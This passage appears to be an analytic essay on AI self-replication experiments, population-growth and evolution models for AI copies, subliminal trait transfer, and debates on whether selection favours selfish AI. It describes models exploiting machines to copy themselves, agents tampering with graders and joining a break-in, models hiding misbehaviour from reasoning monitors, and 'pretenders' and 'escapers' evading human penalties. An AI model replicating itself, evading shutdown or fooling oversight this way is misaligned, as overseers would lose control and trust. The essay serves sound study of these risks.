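Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who thought the trajectory was the really new part. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. GPT-5.4's rate would be only 15% if refusals counted as failures, but refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

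Claude and GPT couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% therefore doesn't mean that Claude copied itself. If the Qwen copy then tried to make another, its success would depend on Qwen's ability, so the rate could be much lower in the second round than in the first.

In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and produced a chain of three copies, in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy made the next, and nobody intervened after the start. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Air and colleagues give a range of 30 to 60 minutes per copy.

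They give no success rate for this kind of run. In a more controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B, they saved each successful copy and tested it repeatedly against the next machine. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, again leaving out refusals. With only one try at each step, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A real population could try many times, so the growth formula below includes both the number of attempts per day and the chance that each one succeeds.

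Another study found a success rate between these extremes. Anthropic co-founder Clark, who writes about AI research, describes an agent that completed the copying stage 88% of the time with ready-made tools. It completed both the earlier stages and the copying in about 37% of attempts.

### Anthropic's forecast for household devices

The Palisade copies needed expensive data-centre chips. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on whether small models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices instead. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2, a later model in the Chinese GLM series, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, where Anthropic had removed some security obstacles.

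Anthropic ran two experiments that reports often merged into one. In the first, researchers split a model that was too large for a single device across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. In the second, an agent found other devices on a private network of eight simulated Android devices and started a smaller model on each one it reached. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, who objected that the network was deliberately unprotected and that the more capable model directing the agent ran on separate servers.

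The TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, about a hundredth of the average speed of the Navier–Stokes agents. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens of reasoning and commands to make one copy, this would take 20 minutes at the speed of those agents and about a day and a half on the TV boxes.

Splitting a model across devices also makes the copy fragile. If each device has a 5% chance of being offline on a given day, all 15 will be online at once less than half the time. Spare devices would help, but the system would then have to take over more of them for every copy.

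Anthropic expected such a system to spread slowly, estimating "a doubling time of days" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*). At three days per doubling, one copy would become a million in about two months. If the population doubled every 54 minutes, it would reach a million in 18 hours.

Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Anthropic forecast that small models would "match this capability level by the end of this year" if they kept improving at their past rate. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* also quotes Anthropic as saying that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after".

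This forecast is easier to meet than some headlines suggested. It appears to mean that small models will soon do what GLM-5.2 already does in simplified tests, not that they will be spreading through people's homes by New Year. Qwen3.6-27B has fewer than 30 billion weights and had already copied itself in the Palisade tests in the spring, though on a data-centre chip. Small models on suitable hardware can therefore already do much of what Anthropic predicted. Household devices are harder because they are slow and so varied, although Anthropic did find that a model with 9 billion weights could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. (It also found that small models succeeded more often after reading notes left by earlier copies, which matters for whether copies can evolve.)

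The forecast runs to the end of December 2026, and news from mid-November doesn't show that it has come true. On 17 November Google reported its first case of an attack tool that finds and exploits software flaws without human involvement. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, a Korean report on the findings, mentions no model that copies itself. That month the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated speculation that "superintelligence" might have caused outages at Microsoft, an airline and a bank. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

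Opinions differ on the timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) quotes Chris Canal, who would have put self-replication in summer 2027, and Michael Bailey, who described Anthropic's test on an emulated network as trivial.

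### Why a laboratory copy is easier than a real one

Sceptics mainly object that the researchers prepared the targets, which Air and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. Each test machine had one fairly simple weakness and none of the defensive layers a company would normally have. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. A real replicator would have to find a machine that was reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale.

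The 54 minutes therefore excludes finding a suitable machine, which may be the longest part of the process. If finding one took five days, cutting the copying time from an hour to a minute would barely change the total. Faster research has the same limitation when training and testing still take months.

The files are also large. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, or 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Such a transfer, followed by chips running at full load, should be easy to notice on a machine that doesn't normally run AI models. It is harder to notice at an AI company, where large transfers and busy chips are routine.

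Suitable machines are also scarce, because only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have the chips these models need. The larger Qwen model needed two H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and Qwen3.6-27B needed a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2. Air and colleagues expect the number of targets to grow as capable models get smaller and more organisations install AI chips.

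A replicator might rent machines if it could obtain money. A thousand copies, each running on a single A100, would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so the population would need a steady income or access to someone else's account. Criminals already steal such access. OhmyNews describes cases from Google's report in which unauthorised use of a victim's computing power and AI services exceeded $100,000 in one day. At the rental prices above, that would pay for roughly 2,000 to 4,000 copies for a day, but most companies would investigate a bill that large.

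### When does the population grow?

METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024, meaning autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, as Air and colleagues summarise it. An agent has to do both for its population to last, and a simple growth formula shows why:

copies after t days = starting copies × e^((p ÷ T − d) × t)

Here p is the share of attempts that produce a working copy, and T is the number of days each attempt takes, including the search for a machine. The removal rate, d, is 1 divided by the average life of a copy in days, so if copies last ten days on average, d is 0.1. The formula assumes that every copy makes one attempt after another and that the rates stay constant.

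The population grows only if p ÷ T is greater than d, which means the average copy has to produce more than one working copy before it fails or someone removes it. The table uses Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate with different times.

| Time per attempt | Average life of a copy | Working copies made in that life | What happens to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 days | 79 | Doubles every 2 hours |
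| 1 day | 10 days | 3.3 | Doubles every 3 days |
| 5 days | 10 days | 0.66 | Halves every 20 days |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 0.66 | Halves every 4 hours |

In the last row, an attempt takes about as long as in the Palisade test, but the population dies out because copies disappear faster than they reproduce. It dies out sooner than the population that needs five days per attempt. Faster copying would help only if it let the average copy make more than one other before being removed. If each attempt took 30 minutes and copies still lasted two hours, each would make 1.3 others on average and the population would grow.

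The ten-day life is the median time companies took to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. It is only a rough guide, because a detected copy still has to be removed, and companies may notice a large AI model sooner than an ordinary intruder. The copies are alike and all rely on the same weakness, so a fix for it could also reduce p everywhere at once.

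Removing most of the copies once would only delay growth. With the three-day doubling time in the second row, a population that lost 90% of its copies would recover in ten days. People would have to keep removing copies, or make new ones harder to create, for the population to keep shrinking.

Growth also slows as machines run out. If a population kept doubling every 54 minutes, one copy would become more than 100 million within a day, and no one has shown that AI systems could reach anywhere near that many suitable machines. Long before then, most attempts would be on machines that already had a copy.

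The formula can include this limit. Let K be the number of machines that are reachable, poorly protected and powerful enough, and suppose that attempts on occupied machines fail. The success rate then falls from p to p × (1 − copies ÷ K), and the population levels off when new copies just replace those that disappear:

final number of copies = K × (1 − d × T ÷ p)

With one attempt a day and an average life of ten days, copies would fill about 70% of the suitable machines. With one attempt an hour, they would fill about 99%. Attempting to copy 24 times as often therefore increases the final population by less than half, while doubling the number of suitable machines doubles it. If there were 1,000 such machines, the slower replicator would level off at about 700 copies, with about 70 disappearing and being replaced each day.

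## Do AI copies and successors differ enough to evolve?

An AI population that levels off at 700 copies and replaces 70 of them a day turns over roughly every ten days. Bacteria with that turnover would almost certainly evolve, but the AI population would not change even after a year if each new copy had the same weights and agent program as its parent.

This exact-copy objection is the main argument against counting AI generations by copying speed. It is sound but applies to fewer cases than it first seems to.

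### What the Price equation counts

George Price worked out an equation around 1970 that splits any evolutionary change into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it in this form:

change in average trait = Σ (change in each type's share × its trait value) + Σ (each type's new share × change in the trait from parent to offspring)

The sign Σ means "add up over all types", and a type's new share is the fraction of offspring that descend from it. The first sum is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of everything else, including copying errors and deliberate changes.

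Suppose half the copies score 2 out of 10 for flattery and the other half score 6, so the average is 4. If the higher-scoring half leave 10% more offspring, their share rises from 50% to 52.4% and the average rises by about 0.1. With exact copying, all of that change comes from the selection term.

Now suppose every copy scores 6. Some copies may still leave more offspring than others, perhaps because they run on better machines. But the gains and losses in share add up to zero, and the equation multiplies each by the same 6, so the selection term is zero. Exact copying makes the other term zero too, and the average stays at 6 however many generations pass.

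Critics have dismissed the equation as a tautology. Frank, who has also called it one, agrees that it is true by definition and cannot predict many generations ahead without further assumptions. That limit doesn't affect the exact-copy objection, which relies only on selection having zero effect among identical copies.

The equation also shows that exact copying prevents evolution only when the population has no differences and no source of new ones. In the mixed population, exact copying helped selection, because the flatterers' offspring were just as flattering as their parents. If each offspring had instead scored 0.2 lower than its parent, the average would have fallen by about 0.1 despite the flatterers' advantage.

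### Where new variants come from

The quickest source of variation between copies is an edited prompt or a saved note, which takes seconds or minutes to write. Later copies inherit the change if they receive the file. Anthropic found that small models replicated more successfully after reading notes left by earlier copies.

Changing the agent program's code takes longer, mostly because of testing. The self-rewriting systems described earlier produced a new agent every two to four hours.

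Further training changes the weights and can create differences that nobody intended. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of one model to prefer owls, using the same recipe and varying only the random seed, which also determined which training examples were drawn. All eight copies named owls in every test answer. But when Vo and colleagues asked them to continue lists of numbers, the share of replies that contained only numbers ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across the copies. This variation mattered for inheritance because only those replies went into the next model's training data.

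Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares this with sexual reproduction. Merging can combine abilities that arose in separate models, but it produces nothing new if the models are identical. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language models outperformed all their specialist parents.

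Training a child on the average of its parents' outputs works less well. A trait that only one parent has comes out at half strength, and after ten such crosses with models that lack it, less than a thousandth remains. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised the same objection to Darwin's theory when many people thought offspring were blends of their parents. Biological inheritance avoids this problem because parents pass on each gene whole or not at all.

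A successor can also learn from a single predecessor's output. Gilestro models the predecessor's knowledge as a list of items with probabilities. The predecessor produces n samples, and the successor learns how often each item appears in them. Any item missing from the samples is lost, and biologists call this random loss genetic drift. On average, diversity (the chance that two random samples differ) falls by a fraction 1/n each generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations, which takes 69 years at six months per generation or four and a half months at one day per generation.

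Adding real data slows the loss of diversity. When inherited samples far outnumber real ones, m real samples per generation preserve about 2m ÷ (2m + 1) of the original diversity. One sample preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%. Preserving rare items takes far more real samples. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. A safety behaviour that matters only in unusual situations could therefore disappear while the model's average performance still looks normal.

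Real networks don't follow the formula exactly. Gilestro trained an image generator repeatedly on its own output, and within 15 generations it went from producing thirty kinds of image to one. When about 10% of the training data was real, it kept producing all thirty. Drift reduces variety within a lineage, but separate lineages lose different parts of that variety, so they become less alike. Selection can then act on the differences between them.

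| Source of difference | Time to a new variant | What descendants inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt or memory | Seconds to minutes | The saved text |
| Changed agent code | Two to four hours, with testing | The saved code |
| Further training | Hours for a small model, days or weeks for a leading one | New weights |
| Merging | Minutes to average the files, hours to test the result | A mixture of the parents' weights |
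| Training on a predecessor's output | Hours for a small model, months for a leading one trained from scratch | Traits that the output carries, plus those of the starting model |

Only the figure for agent code comes from measured runs. The others are rough estimates.

### Waiting for a variant

Since exact copies don't count as a new generation, the time that matters is the time until a new variant appears that descendants can inherit. Copying speed still determines how quickly that variant spreads:

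time per evolutionary step = wait for a useful variant + time for it to spread

Suppose copying takes an hour and a useful variant has a 10% advantage. The variant will grow from one in 1,000 copies to 99% of the population in 121 rounds of copying, or about five days. If a useful variant appears only once every 60 days, waiting for one and letting it spread takes 65 days in total. Halving the copying time would shorten that by two and a half days, while halving the wait would shorten it by 30.

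The wait and the copying time are linked if copies edit themselves as they reproduce. A population that copies twice as fast then produces twice as many variants in the same time, so both parts of the sum shrink. A self-copying system that rewrites its own instructions could therefore evolve much faster than one that only copies files, even if both copy at the same rate.

### Traits that nobody selected

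Anyone can read an edited prompt or a changed line of code. Training on another model's output is harder to check, because it can pass on traits that no reader could find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, named it subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

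1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example through a prompt telling it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

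The student often names the teacher's animal even though it was trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

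Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student learning to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also changes what it writes about animals. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, the students picked up almost none of the trait.

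This explanation fits the main condition Cloud and colleagues found, that teacher and student must share a base model or closely match in behaviour. Different models represent "cat" with different internal directions, so a pattern that carries the trait in one model may not carry it in another. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as judged by the measure used to train the teacher.

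Later work suggests that a shared base strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, and found some transfer in every case. In the tests with number lists, when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

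The gap narrowed when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, a richer signal that developers also use. There, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of the detailed tests used very small models, so Tang and colleagues caution that the strength of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when training changed all the weights. It also nearly vanished when the student's standard opening instructions were missing at test time, with the wolf figure dropping from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but their model had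 only 160 million weights.

Such a trait matters for evolution mainly if it lasts beyond one step. Vo and colleagues followed three lineages for ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on number lists from the generation before. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated base model mentioned them in none of 300 answers.

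After the first step, the trait lost about 10% of its strength per generation on average, so the transmission term in the Price equation was negative. As long as lineages with the trait are rare, they would need to leave about 11% more successors than their rivals to keep the population's average level of the trait steady. An unselected trait like this would fade sooner if generations were shorter. At the average rate, it halves roughly every six generations, which would take three years with half-yearly generations and less than a week with daily ones.

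The trait faded more slowly in later generations, and part of the fading was only in the models' behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the shift. Adding that shift to the untreated base model made it mention owls even without the instructions. A developer who tested only behaviour, and only without the instructions, would have concluded that the trait was gone.

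The results are limited because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages for having teachers that produced plenty of usable data. A fourth lineage, whose teacher mostly answered in words, did not pass on the trait. The trait was also a harmless preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in such studies, a student that talks about owls may have acquired only the concept of owls, not the teacher's liking for them.

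Students can also end up with a different trait from their teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes raised the student's preference for another colour more than for the teacher's favourite. Training on a teacher's output can therefore introduce new variation as well as pass on old traits.

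A trait can spread without giving a model any advantage. If a lineage wins customers because it writes better code, its hidden traits spread too, as long as they survive each round of training. This is most likely when a developer repeatedly updates one base model using data from earlier versions, which is also much quicker than training each successor from scratch. According to Gilestro, more than 98% of the data in some documented alignment pipelines (the training that shapes a model's behaviour) was already synthetic.

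### Could careful copying keep values fixed?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about the long run in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

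Suppose one bit in a million of a stored model goes wrong each year. A 119-gigabyte model, the size of the larger Qwen model in the Palisade tests, would collect about 950,000 wrong bits in a year. With three copies and a majority vote on each bit, about three would remain wrong. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit is about 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent. Repeating the vote every year would keep the file intact for a very long time.

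Storage alone protects only a file that never changes. A system that learns or builds successors also needs deliberate checks. For example, a stored original could examine each successor and reject any whose values have shifted. Checking values is much harder than comparing bits. The values of current models are spread through the same weights as their skills, so a model can't keep its values in a separate, fixed file while it updates everything else. The owl experiments show that a check on behaviour alone can miss something that the weights still contain.

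Shorter generations also require more reliable checks. If each generation is checked once, with a 0.1% chance of missing a harmful change, a lineage with half-yearly generations has a 98% chance of going ten years without a miss. With daily generations, the chance is under 3%. To bring it back to 98%, the chance of a miss per check would have to fall to about one in 180,000.

The argument also assumes that whoever controls the copying wants stability. If many systems compete, those that skip the checks might reproduce sooner, and selection would then favour them. Finnveden and colleagues claim that lasting stability would be feasible, but unmanaged populations may not tend towards it. A single institution that controlled all copying could enforce the checks, but a loose population of replicators probably couldn't.

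Error correction preserves whatever values a system starts with, good or bad. If a flaw is present when the checking begins, each later check compares successors with the flawed original and rejects any that fix the flaw. A lineage that can't drift is therefore safe only if people got its values right before locking them in.

### Where speed turns into evolution

Shorter copying times by themselves only produce more copies, or at most let an existing variant outcompete the others sooner. The 54-minute copies in the Palisade test are therefore evidence about how fast AI systems could spread, but they provide little evidence about how fast those systems could evolve.

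Shorter generations most clearly speed up evolution in agent programs, because every saved edit can create a new variant within minutes and descendants inherit it exactly. The effect is next clearest in models that developers keep updating from a shared base. Each round of updates takes days or weeks, but it changes the weights and can bring in traits that nobody chose. Merging models speeds up evolution only while the parents still differ, and Gilestro notes that merging populations stagnate as their members grow alike. Models retrained from scratch vary a great deal, but their generations can't yet get very short.

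Self-replicating AIs could evolve faster if copies saved changes to their own prompts, notes or code and passed them on, even if their weights stayed identical. Most replication tests so far have measured whether a copy works, not whether copies come to differ in ways that help them spread.

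## Would people or the environment choose which AI systems reproduce?

If AI copies develop differences that they pass on, some variants will spread and others will disappear. Shorter generations make this happen sooner, but they don't determine which variants spread. Someone who bred a new generation of dogs every day would still get the kind of dogs they chose, while stray dogs breeding at the same pace would evolve into whatever survives best on the street. Researchers disagree about whether AI is more like the bred dogs or the strays, and about how easily one situation could turn into the other.

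### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks argues that competition will do the choosing, whatever any single developer intends. By a selfish AI he means one that pursues its own interests with little regard for humans. His argument has two premises:

- Companies and armed forces that compete with each other will weaken their safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
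- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that make animals such as ants cooperate are missing in AI development.

If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish even if nobody designs them that way.

He illustrates this with two instructions that a company might give its AI agent, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". The two agents behave alike most of the time. But when breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, only the agent with the looser instruction can take the opportunity. It does slightly better on average, so its owner gains business and other companies copy it. Checks on the agents weaken in a similar way. A company reviews its agent's work carefully at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and drops the reviews to save money. If AI systems then take over the development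 of their successors, people also lose influence over the next generation.

Hendrycks contrasts this with a scenario he thinks is highly improbable, in which one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly everyone and so shapes nearly all AI. With many developers, one careful company can't prevent the first outcome, because less careful companies' agents outcompete its own.

The example of the two instructions does not show that agents would become selfish in Hendrycks's sense. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught benefits its owner, so selection favours agents that are ruthless on their owner's behalf. For agents to become selfish, selection must also favour those that protect themselves against their owners. Hendrycks suggests that it will, because an agent that nobody switches off gets more done. But an owner who notices an agent resisting shutdown has a good reason to replace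 it.

### The comparison with domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this tells us little about the result. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places evolving populations on several scales, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features. In textbook Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in small, undirected ways. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rivals, make large changes at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planning directs more of it.

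Boudry and Friederich compare today's AI to domesticated animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over reproduction, so most house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, so competition among dogs doesn't favour attacking people. If companies and customers want obedient AI, ruthless market competition could likewise favour obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

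Being less Darwinian doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics partly by sharing genes across lineages, although Boudry and Friederich argue that such sharing, when it is free, weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that AI could similarly find useful code elsewhere and add it to its own. Boudry and Friederich also mention that self-improving AI might eventually direct the changes itself. Its evolution would then be less Darwinian, but people would have no control over it. For safety, the important part of the comparison with domestication is who controls reproduction.

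### Does breeding for intelligence weaken the breeder?

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction with their breeder and ecosystem scenarios. They think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which is what lets people control other species. Developers who succeed could therefore lose some of their control over the AI.

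The ecosystem scenario doesn't require high intelligence. Programs in Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts with no intelligence. Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. They also propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing what selection rewards so that deception brings no advantage.

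Boudry answered in May 2026 with an essay published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length on his own site. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

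Chess is a weak test of this because a chess program can only move pieces, while agents that use tools can also act on whatever is grading them. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power, so Boudry could still be right about motives. But it does support the weaker claim that more capable systems are better at defeating controls, which is all Müller and colleagues need.

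Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about what happens when many people choose. Some people who modify open-weight models will select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry says it is breeding by many breeders, which is how medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that because people's tastes vary, AI systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

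Boudry is right that a model someone picks for hacking has not evolved blindly. But when many people breed models, one of them could produce a dangerous line even if the average line is safe. Open-weight models already lack the central control that Müller and colleagues want, because nobody can withdraw a trait from every copy.

### Helping as insurance

People may also partly control which AI systems reproduce, as in the model behind Lo and Zhao's simulation of helpful and selfish AI.

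Each AI system is either helpful, spending a fraction c of its resources on helping people, or selfish, spending everything on its own replication. Each generation has a probability p of a failure that hits every copy in a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared weights. After a failure, people restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. So s measures how accurately people direct their help, and at 50% they don't distinguish between the two types.

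Selection favours helpful behaviour only if people give helpful systems something that selfish ones don't get. Making people richer isn't enough, because if helpful AI does this and people buy more chips, selfish systems can use those chips too, without having helped to provide them.

Restoration after a failure can do this. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times but recovers worst from a failure. Helping is like paying for insurance, and selection favours buying a certain amount of it. If people offer restoration but no rewards in normal times, and s is above 50%, then

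favoured share of helpful behaviour = p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s) ÷ (2s − 1) − (1 − p) × k ÷ (2s − 1)

Here k is the AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. The term p ÷ c is the value of helping as insurance. The term with 1 − s subtracts the restoration that selfish systems get by mistake, and the term with k subtracts what a lineage can do for itself. If the result is below zero, selection favours no helping.

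The table applies the formula to a 5% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping.

| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | AI can't restore itself (k = 0) | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 74% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When failures are rarer, the insurance is worth less and the limits are stricter. With a 2% chance of failure and the same cost, people must direct their help with more than about 85.5% accuracy even if the AI can't restore itself at all. Once k reaches about 0.20, selection favours no helping even with perfect accuracy, although people are still five times as good at restoring the systems as the systems are themselves.

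Rewards in normal times can achieve more than restoration alone. If people give a bonus B, measured as a fraction of a system's normal growth, selection favours helping all the time when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

At 90% accuracy, a bonus of 12.5% is enough to cover a 10% cost.

Lo and Zhao also show how these incentives could disappear. AI lineages may invest in self-repair, switching to it abruptly once it protects them better than helping people does. If the amount of human help is fixed, a growing AI population may also leave too little for each system. Judging AI behaviour takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still get much of the benefit. If everyone benefits equally, selection among humans eliminates those who do.

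Nobody has measured p, k or s for real AI systems. The formula also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, but copies with identical weights may tend to make the same choice. If they do, the lineage can't reduce its risk by having some copies help while others don't.

### Penalties that are too weak or too harsh

At present people can do more than help the systems they like. They can refuse to deploy or pay for the others. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that removes part of the offspring of any system that people judge to be selfish, and they compare four types of AI system:

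- **Selfish systems** spend nothing on helping.
- **Compliant systems** give up 10% of their growth to help people.
- **Pretenders** give up 15% to look helpful while remaining selfish.
- **Escapers** give up 20% to reproduce where people can't penalise them.

People misjudge 10% of the selfish and compliant systems. The next table shows each type's growth, where 1 is the growth of a selfish system that faces no penalty.

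| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Pretender | Escaper | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Selfish |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretender |

Compliant systems outcompete the others only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, selfish systems lose less from being penalized than they would from helping. A harsher penalty hurts the compliant systems that people misjudge, while systems that escape or only pretend to comply avoid it entirely.

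Better judgement makes strong penalties safer to use. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, no penalty is too harsh if people misjudge only 5% of systems, but no penalty works if they misjudge 30%. Penalties also fail if pretending to help takes less effort than helping, and pretending may well take little effort. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

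### When control ends

Suppose the penalties work and most AI systems become helpful, but people then lose control of replication. Which types spread would then depend on the rewards and restoration people still provide. If these don't favour helping, helpful systems will become less common, no matter how long people had bred for helpfulness.

Selection can't bring back a type that no longer exists. If people had eliminated every fully selfish system before they stopped choosing which systems reproduce, the population would settle at the least helpful type that remained. This would provide some protection, at least until a mutation or redesign produced a less helpful type.

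A gap between the end of control and the start of accurate rewards can do lasting damage, because helpful systems must later recover from whatever share remains. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 5% in every generation and nothing offsets this for a year. If a generation lasts six months, the ratio of always-helpful to selfish systems falls by about 10%. If a generation lasts a day, the ratio falls by a factor of about 135 million, so there might be no helpful systems left to reward. This assumes that the 5% reduction per generation stays the same when generations get shorter.

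### What shorter generations do to each argument

As with the flattering chatbot, shorter generations strengthen Hendrycks's argument only where competition also speeds up. Agents that trade securities against each other could face a new round of competition every day, so the looser instruction might spread quickly among them.

Boudry expects ferality to be far off, a view that depends partly on how many generations dangerous drives would need. At one generation per day, a thousand generations would take less than three years. But his later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, refers to millions of rounds of selection, and a million daily generations would take more than 2,700 years. Even at the Palisade test's 54 minutes per copy, a million rounds would take about a century. Boudry derives neither number, so it is unclear how much time short generations would save. The odds formula gives much smaller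 numbers, such as 121 generations for a 10% advantage, but it describes the spread of one existing variant. A complex drive might need many variants, one after another.

If each generation still brings the same gain in intelligence, shorter generations make Müller and colleagues' argument more pressing, because AI systems would catch up sooner with the people breeding them. If daily generations each bring a tiny gain, intelligence may grow no faster than before.

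In Lo and Zhao's model, shorter generations matter most for AI that can grow without people. Under their assumptions, such a population eventually eliminates humans if the helping that selection favours is too little to sustain them, and if

AI growth per generation without human help × AI generations per human generation > human growth per generation

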